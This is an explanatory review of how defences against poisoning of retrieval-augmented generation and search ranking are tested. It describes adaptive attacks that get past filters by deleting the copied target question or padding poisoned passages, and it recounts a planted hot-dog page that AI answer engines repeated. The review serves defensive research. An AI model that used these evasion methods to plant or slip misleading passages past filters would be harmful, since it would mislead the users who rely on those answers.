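Researchers working on image classifiers encountered the first problem years ago, as Mohanty and colleagues recount. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods by optimising an attack against each one. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven worked mainly by hiding useful gradients from the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues later did the same with thirteen more defences, with the same outcome. Researchers concluded that a defence needs testing against an attacker who knows how it works and can adapt to it.

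Few search defences get such a test. Xu and colleagues name only two of the RAG defences in their survey, RobustRAG and RAGShield, as notable exceptions.

Mohanty and colleagues ran the test on their own defence, TriShieldRAG. It screens documents as they enter the collection, reorders the retrieved passages by how trustworthy they seem, and compares the answers of three language models. It cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG's original passages on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. But those passages begin with a copy of the target question, and the screening step relied heavily on that copy. Without the copied question, and with a plausible title on each document, the attack succeeded on 62% of questions when the defence was in place and 56% when it was not. On HotpotQA the rates were 85% and 86%.

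The three language models couldn't make up for the failed screening because they all read the same poisoned passages. When every passage was poisoned, their agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 while the attack succeeded on almost 99% of questions.

Getting around the defence did make the attack less effective. Against the undefended system, the attack succeeded on 79% of questions with the copied question and 56% without it, probably because the shorter passages were harder to retrieve or less convincing. But a defender who had seen only the first test would have expected a success rate of 1%.

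### Clues in the test data

Kumar and Sahaym (2026) reviewed 21 published evaluations of RAG defences in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* and found that many other defences may owe their results to the same kind of clue. In eight evaluations, the poisoned passages contained the target question word for word. Five more had a different giveaway, such as a repeated fragment or an unusual length. In one of those datasets, word count alone separated poisoned from genuine passages almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. Two evaluations used passages without the question, and the other six were not described in enough detail to tell.

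To measure how much the copied question matters as a clue, Kumar and Sahaym deleted it from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still found 93% of the shortened passages. The RAGuard filter missed 19.1% of the original passages and 76.3% of the shortened ones. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own reconstruction of RAGuard, so the original filter might do somewhat better.

In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), RAGuard's developers had reported that the filter remained highly effective in two tests they called adaptive. GPT-4 reworded the poisoned passages in one test, and people rewrote them in the other. The difference between these results suggests that rewording a passage is a weak substitute for working out what the filter depends on and removing it.

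A detector can also have a high AUC and still miss most attacks. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own detector on poisoned medical passages that were much shorter than the genuine ones, and it caught all of them. They then padded the poisoned passages to normal length with shuffled words. The AUC was still 0.953, because most poisoned passages still scored as more suspicious than most genuine ones. But 98.6% of the poisoned passages now scored below the detector's threshold, so it missed them. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false alarms would have reduced the share missed to 32.1%, but a defender would first have to notice the problem.

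Of the 21 evaluations, 12 didn't report a false-alarm rate at the threshold the defence used. Without that figure, readers can't tell a good filter from one that throws out almost everything.

### The scoring rule can change the winner

Most RAG papers count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, scored responses this way and then had a language model judge whether each one endorsed the false answer or only mentioned it. The table gives the results for 100 Natural Questions queries with one poisoned passage each.

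| Defence | Responses containing the false answer | Responses endorsing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Warning in the prompt | 70 | 55 |
| Keyword vote, adapted from RobustRAG | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

The keyword vote does best in the first column and TrustRAG does best in the second. TrustRAG often makes the language model explain why it treats a passage as unreliable, and a response such as "one source says a month, but this is unreliable" contains the false answer while rejecting it.

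When measured by string counting, TrustRAG appeared to have no net benefit on HotpotQA. It removed the false answer from 20 responses and added it to 20 others. Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 pairs of responses and confirmed 16 of the improvements but only 6 of the new failures. String counting had therefore understated the defence's benefit, whereas the clues in the poisoned passages tend to make defences look more effective than they are.

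The number of poisoned passages per question matters just as much, because a detector can look excellent when tested with one number and useless with another. One detector based on retrieval scores stopped 59 of 60 successful attacks when there was one poisoned passage per question. With five, it stopped none, because the poisoned passages had become the norm that it compared each passage with.

### Shared test benches

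Xu and colleagues list seven benchmarks that compare several RAG defences, but each has its own rules, and none lets developers test a defence of their choice against a standard set of attacks. They therefore warn against ranking headline results from different papers. For instance, PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate on Natural Questions and RobustRAG's certified accuracy measure different things under different assumptions.

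A proposed test bench would cover six stages, from the original sources through indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly and answer generation to the clean-up after an attack. Researchers could add an attack or a defence at any stage. Each defence would face an attacker who knows everything about it except its secrets, such as passwords. Each result would come with a short card listing the attacker's access and budget, the system under attack, the effect on ordinary answers, the added delay and the uncertainty. The test bench is a specification and not yet working software.

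Dahal and Xiong have released software that does part of this testing. It compares four responses to each question, with and without the attack and with and without the defence, so it also shows any harm the defence does when there is no attack. *GuardRAG* (2026), which introduces another RAG defence, includes adaptive tests. However, one of its measures is whether at least three poisoned documents reach the top ten, and results on that measure are hard to compare with those of other studies.

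Two collections are useful for testing ranking models and dense retrievers. BestIR, which accompanies the survey by Liu and colleagues, is meant to gather every known dataset for testing how robust search systems are to attacks and to unfamiliar queries and documents. Chen and colleagues built the DARA dataset to compare detectors. Both collections let defenders test on the same data without rebuilding every attack.

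A stored adversarial document is designed to fool a particular model, and its text stays the same when it is used against a new one. A shared collection of these documents is therefore a good minimum test, but a defence that passes it still needs testing against an attack designed to defeat it.

### Collections that change

Some flaws in the tests make attacks look more effective than they would be in real search, starting with the collection. MS MARCO's passages stay the same throughout an experiment, whereas web pages come and go and search engines update their models.

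*Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how attacks perform when search results change. Its attack, RELEVANT, tries to promote one document for a whole group of related queries, such as "shoes for running" and "hiking shoe". The target documents started at around 95th to 100th in lists of 100. In each of four rounds, the researchers changed the collection or the training data and updated the ranking model. RELEVANT and another attack, PAT, could adapt after each round, while the added query words stayed the same.

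| Conditions | RELEVANT: places gained | PAT: places gained | Added query words: places gained | RELEVANT: share in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 36.7 | 21.6 | 32.6 | 6.5% |
| New documents arrive | 34.2 | 18.3 | 30.1 | 3.2% |
| Documents disappear | 55.3 | 32.8 | 46.2 | 15.8% |
| Engine retrains against fast climbers | 17.4 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 0.8% |

New documents only slightly changed the number of places gained, though they halved the share of RELEVANT's documents that reached the top ten. The attacks did better when documents disappeared, but part of that gain probably had nothing to do with the attack. A page in 97th place would move up about ten places without any editing if a random tenth of the pages above it disappeared.

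The attacks lost most of their effect when the engine flagged documents that had climbed more than 20 places in a round and trained the ranking model to place them lower. RELEVANT still raised documents 17 places on average but rarely got them into the top ten. Adding query words, which had worked almost as well as RELEVANT on the fixed collection, lost more than three-quarters of its effect.

This is direct evidence that gains can fade, but the test favoured the engine. Liu and colleagues used the attacked documents as the suspicious ones, so they didn't count the honest pages that the engine would have wrongly penalised. A page about a storm may climb 80 places on the day the storm arrives, and a real engine would need some way to avoid penalising it.

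### When competitors respond

Other publishers also react when a competitor edits a document to rank higher. *CSP* (2025), which introduces a simulator for ranking competitions, describes experiments in which students edited documents over several rounds to outrank one another. It argues that most retrieval research treats the collection as static, although rankings give publishers a reason to keep changing it. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman and Tennenholtz, 2026) shows mathematically that such a competition may never settle when the engine deliberately varies its results, because publishers may always have a reason to make another edit. Published studies of attacks usually measure the gain after the first edit, before other publishers respond.

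If the publishers of all ten pages in a ranked list use the same method, their average gain in rank is zero, however good the method is. The ranks always add up to 55, so one page can only move up if another moves down.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested this with AI search by varying the share of pages that used rewriting methods meant to make a language model cite them earlier. Most of the methods had little effect to begin with, and the gains shrank as more publishers used them. Moving a page higher among the documents given to the language model was far more effective than rewriting it. Some attacks on the language model alone may also work less well in real search. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, cite a benchmark in which methods that worked in isolation often failed when pages first had to get through retrieval and reranking.

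More sophisticated optimisation can recover some of the lost advantage. Sourirajan and colleagues trained a model to analyse rival pages and then select how to rewrite its own. They measured a page's visibility by how many of the answer's words cite it and how early those words appear. With five pages per question, an unedited page had about 20% of the visibility. When rivals were not optimised, the best single rewriting style raised this to 23.4%, and their method to 32.6%. The method also lost its advantage more slowly than the alternatives as rivals began to optimise.

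These studies are about ordinary optimisation and mostly use legitimate edits, so we can only infer how their findings apply to adversarial documents. Competition would make an attack less effective if many people used it. It offers much less protection against one attacker with an unusual method, or on a subject where nobody else is competing for rank.

### What deployed engines add

Published attacks usually fool a model that processes only text, but a search engine can also use information about where the text comes from. PageRank, Google's original ranking algorithm, ranks a page higher when important pages link to it. Adding a sentence to the page doesn't change those links. If text made up 60% of a page's final score, an edit that raised its text score by 0.3 would add only 0.18 to the total. An attacker would then also need to build up links, or publish on a site that already has them.

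Search engines can also limit queries, which hampers attacks that test each edit against the target's real ranking, unless the attacker can download the model.

Engines can also ban behaviour without having to recognise it from the text alone. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Google policy against publishing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or AI wrote them. Because the policy is about purpose and scale, it doesn't prohibit an honest page written with AI, but it might not prohibit a single planted page either.

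Search companies keep the details of their defences private because publishing them would help spammers. Published papers therefore can't show how well those defences work. An attack that succeeds on 90% of MS MARCO documents might succeed often on Google or almost never.

### A planted page about hot dogs

Real incidents show that the defences can fail. In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and put himself first. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* quotes him saying that the site doesn't get much traffic. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims. CleanTechnica's *hacking ai in simple ways to spread misinformation* (2026) reports that the claims appeared in both Google's Gemini app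 and the AI Overviews above its search results, but that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat them as fact.

Germain chose a subject on which probably no honest page competed with his, and he didn't need gradients, a surrogate model or repeated queries. Link signals help an engine choose between pages, but they are much less useful when only one page answers the question. The tests on MS MARCO may therefore exaggerate the danger for popular queries and understate it for obscure ones.

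The chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it wasn't satire, which Futurism reports seemed to work. Futurism also quotes Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant, who says companies can get cited by publishing a list of the best products and putting their own first. He pointed to Google's AI results for hair transplant clinics in Turkey as an example. These individual cases show that such manipulation is possible, but not how often it works.

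### Spam policies and removal

Google's spam policies now also cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers, a change that Corbeels (2026), in *Google AI Spam Policy*, dates to May 2026. The policy is hard to enforce. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites a Cornell Tech paper on why manipulation is difficult to stop at the source.

There are signs of progress on lists in which companies rank themselves first. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a search specialist's analysis in which AI Overviews cited such lists 38% less often than before, though most of the citations remained. Of the AI answers that did use one of these pages, 83% left out the company that had ranked itself first. These results fit the idea that gains fade, but they don't show whether Google's policy, a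 new model or something else was responsible.

Schwartz (2026) reports in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* that Google's John Mueller, when asked about such lists in October, said Google's systems would eventually catch up. Mueller may be right, but a seller who profits for three months before then may still think the page was worth writing.

Spammers can also exploit a trusted site's reputation by publishing on it. In the same month, Google extended its advice on user-posted spam to cover tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*). Montti (2026), in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, sees this as a sign of where Google will impose manual penalties next. Defences that judge a page by the site it appears on can miss this kind of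 spam.

A company that runs its own RAG system can control sources more tightly by recording who uploaded each document, restricting who may upload, and removing everything from an account that turns out to be malicious. Xu and colleagues recommend more work on such controls, including cryptographic records that link an answer to its evidence. These records can show where a claim came from but not whether it is true. Mohanty and colleagues point out that deleting a document does not remove any poisoned answer the system has already stored for reuse.

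### The cost per query

Search companies also have to pay for the computing that any defence needs, and academic tests often leave this cost out. RobustMask, for example, averages the scores of randomly masked copies of each document. With 100 copies of each of 1,000 candidates, the ranking model has to run 100,000 times per query instead of 1,000. A model that scores 10,000 passages a second would take ten seconds instead of a tenth of a second.

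Liu and colleagues, who developed RobustMask, describe its overhead as low because the ranking model is small and graphics processors can score the copies in parallel. Parallel scoring shortens the wait, but 100 copies still require 100 times as much computation. They compared different numbers of copies only on the small TREC set, because the 6,980 MS MARCO queries would have taken too long. At 10,000 passages a second, those queries take about 12 minutes without masking and more than 19 hours with 100 copies.

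Protecting only the top results would be much cheaper. The engine could sort all 1,000 candidates as usual and then apply the masking to the top 50:

1,000 + (50 × 100) = 6,000 runs

This takes six times the normal computation instead of 100 times. An adversarial document that fools the ordinary model would still have to get past the masked one to reach the first page. Ranking quality hardly changed between 50, 100 and 200 copies in the developers' tests, so the engine could probably use 50 copies and reduce the total to 3,500 runs. Nobody seems to have tested how well this shortcut resists attacks.

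The shortcut would let an attacker with many documents fill the top 50 and push out a good page before the masked model scores it. The shortcut would also weaken any certificate, because the engine wouldn't have a masked score for a page in 600th place and so couldn't bound how far an edit might raise it.

Checking documents when they enter the collection takes even less computation, because a classifier that reads only the passage needs to run once per passage, not once per query. Screening all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages would take as many runs as answering 88 queries with full masking, though the engine would have to repeat the check for every edited page and whenever the classifier changed.

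Kumar and Sahaym timed several RAG filters on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. They also measured how many genuine passages each filter flagged, averaged over four collections.

| Filter | Time per query | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DRS (unusual vectors) | 0.4 ms | 10.3% |
| RAGDefender | 19 ms | 5.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 125 ms | 24.4% |
| RAGuard | 487 ms | 9.8% |
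| Perplexity filter | 503 ms | 0.3% |
| Contradiction check from ReliabilityRAG | 7,258 ms | 42.0% |

A graphics processor would speed up the slower filters considerably. But slower filters didn't reliably make fewer mistakes, since the slowest one flagged the most genuine passages. DRS took almost no time to run, but its threshold was supposed to flag only 1% of genuine passages and in practice flagged ten times as many.

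### Do research incentives favour attacks?

A common explanation for the shortage of defences is that an attack paper needs only one success, while a defence has to work against every known attack. Defences do take more experiments to test. Testing an attack on two datasets and three models takes six experiments, while testing a defence against five attacks on the same datasets and models takes 30, or 60 if an adaptive version of each attack is added.

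Counts of published papers only partly support this explanation. The survey of neural search lists far more attacks than defences, as the explanation predicts. But the RAG survey includes almost as many defence papers as attack papers, which is hard to reconcile with a strong bias against defences, even allowing for how its experts chose the papers.

Kumar and Sahaym's review also casts doubt on the idea that a defence has to withstand every known attack. Researchers published many of those defences after testing them on a few closely related attacks, often without reporting false alarms. The incentive may therefore affect the quality of defence papers more than their number. Researchers who build a strong attack against their own defence risk ruining their main result. Mohanty and colleagues did this and reported their defence's failure in the abstract, but one example doesn't show how journals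 and conferences usually treat such papers.

All of this is inference from published work. Comparing the acceptance rates of attack and defence papers would give better evidence, as would checking whether reviewers more often reject defences that fail an adaptive test than defences that never underwent one.
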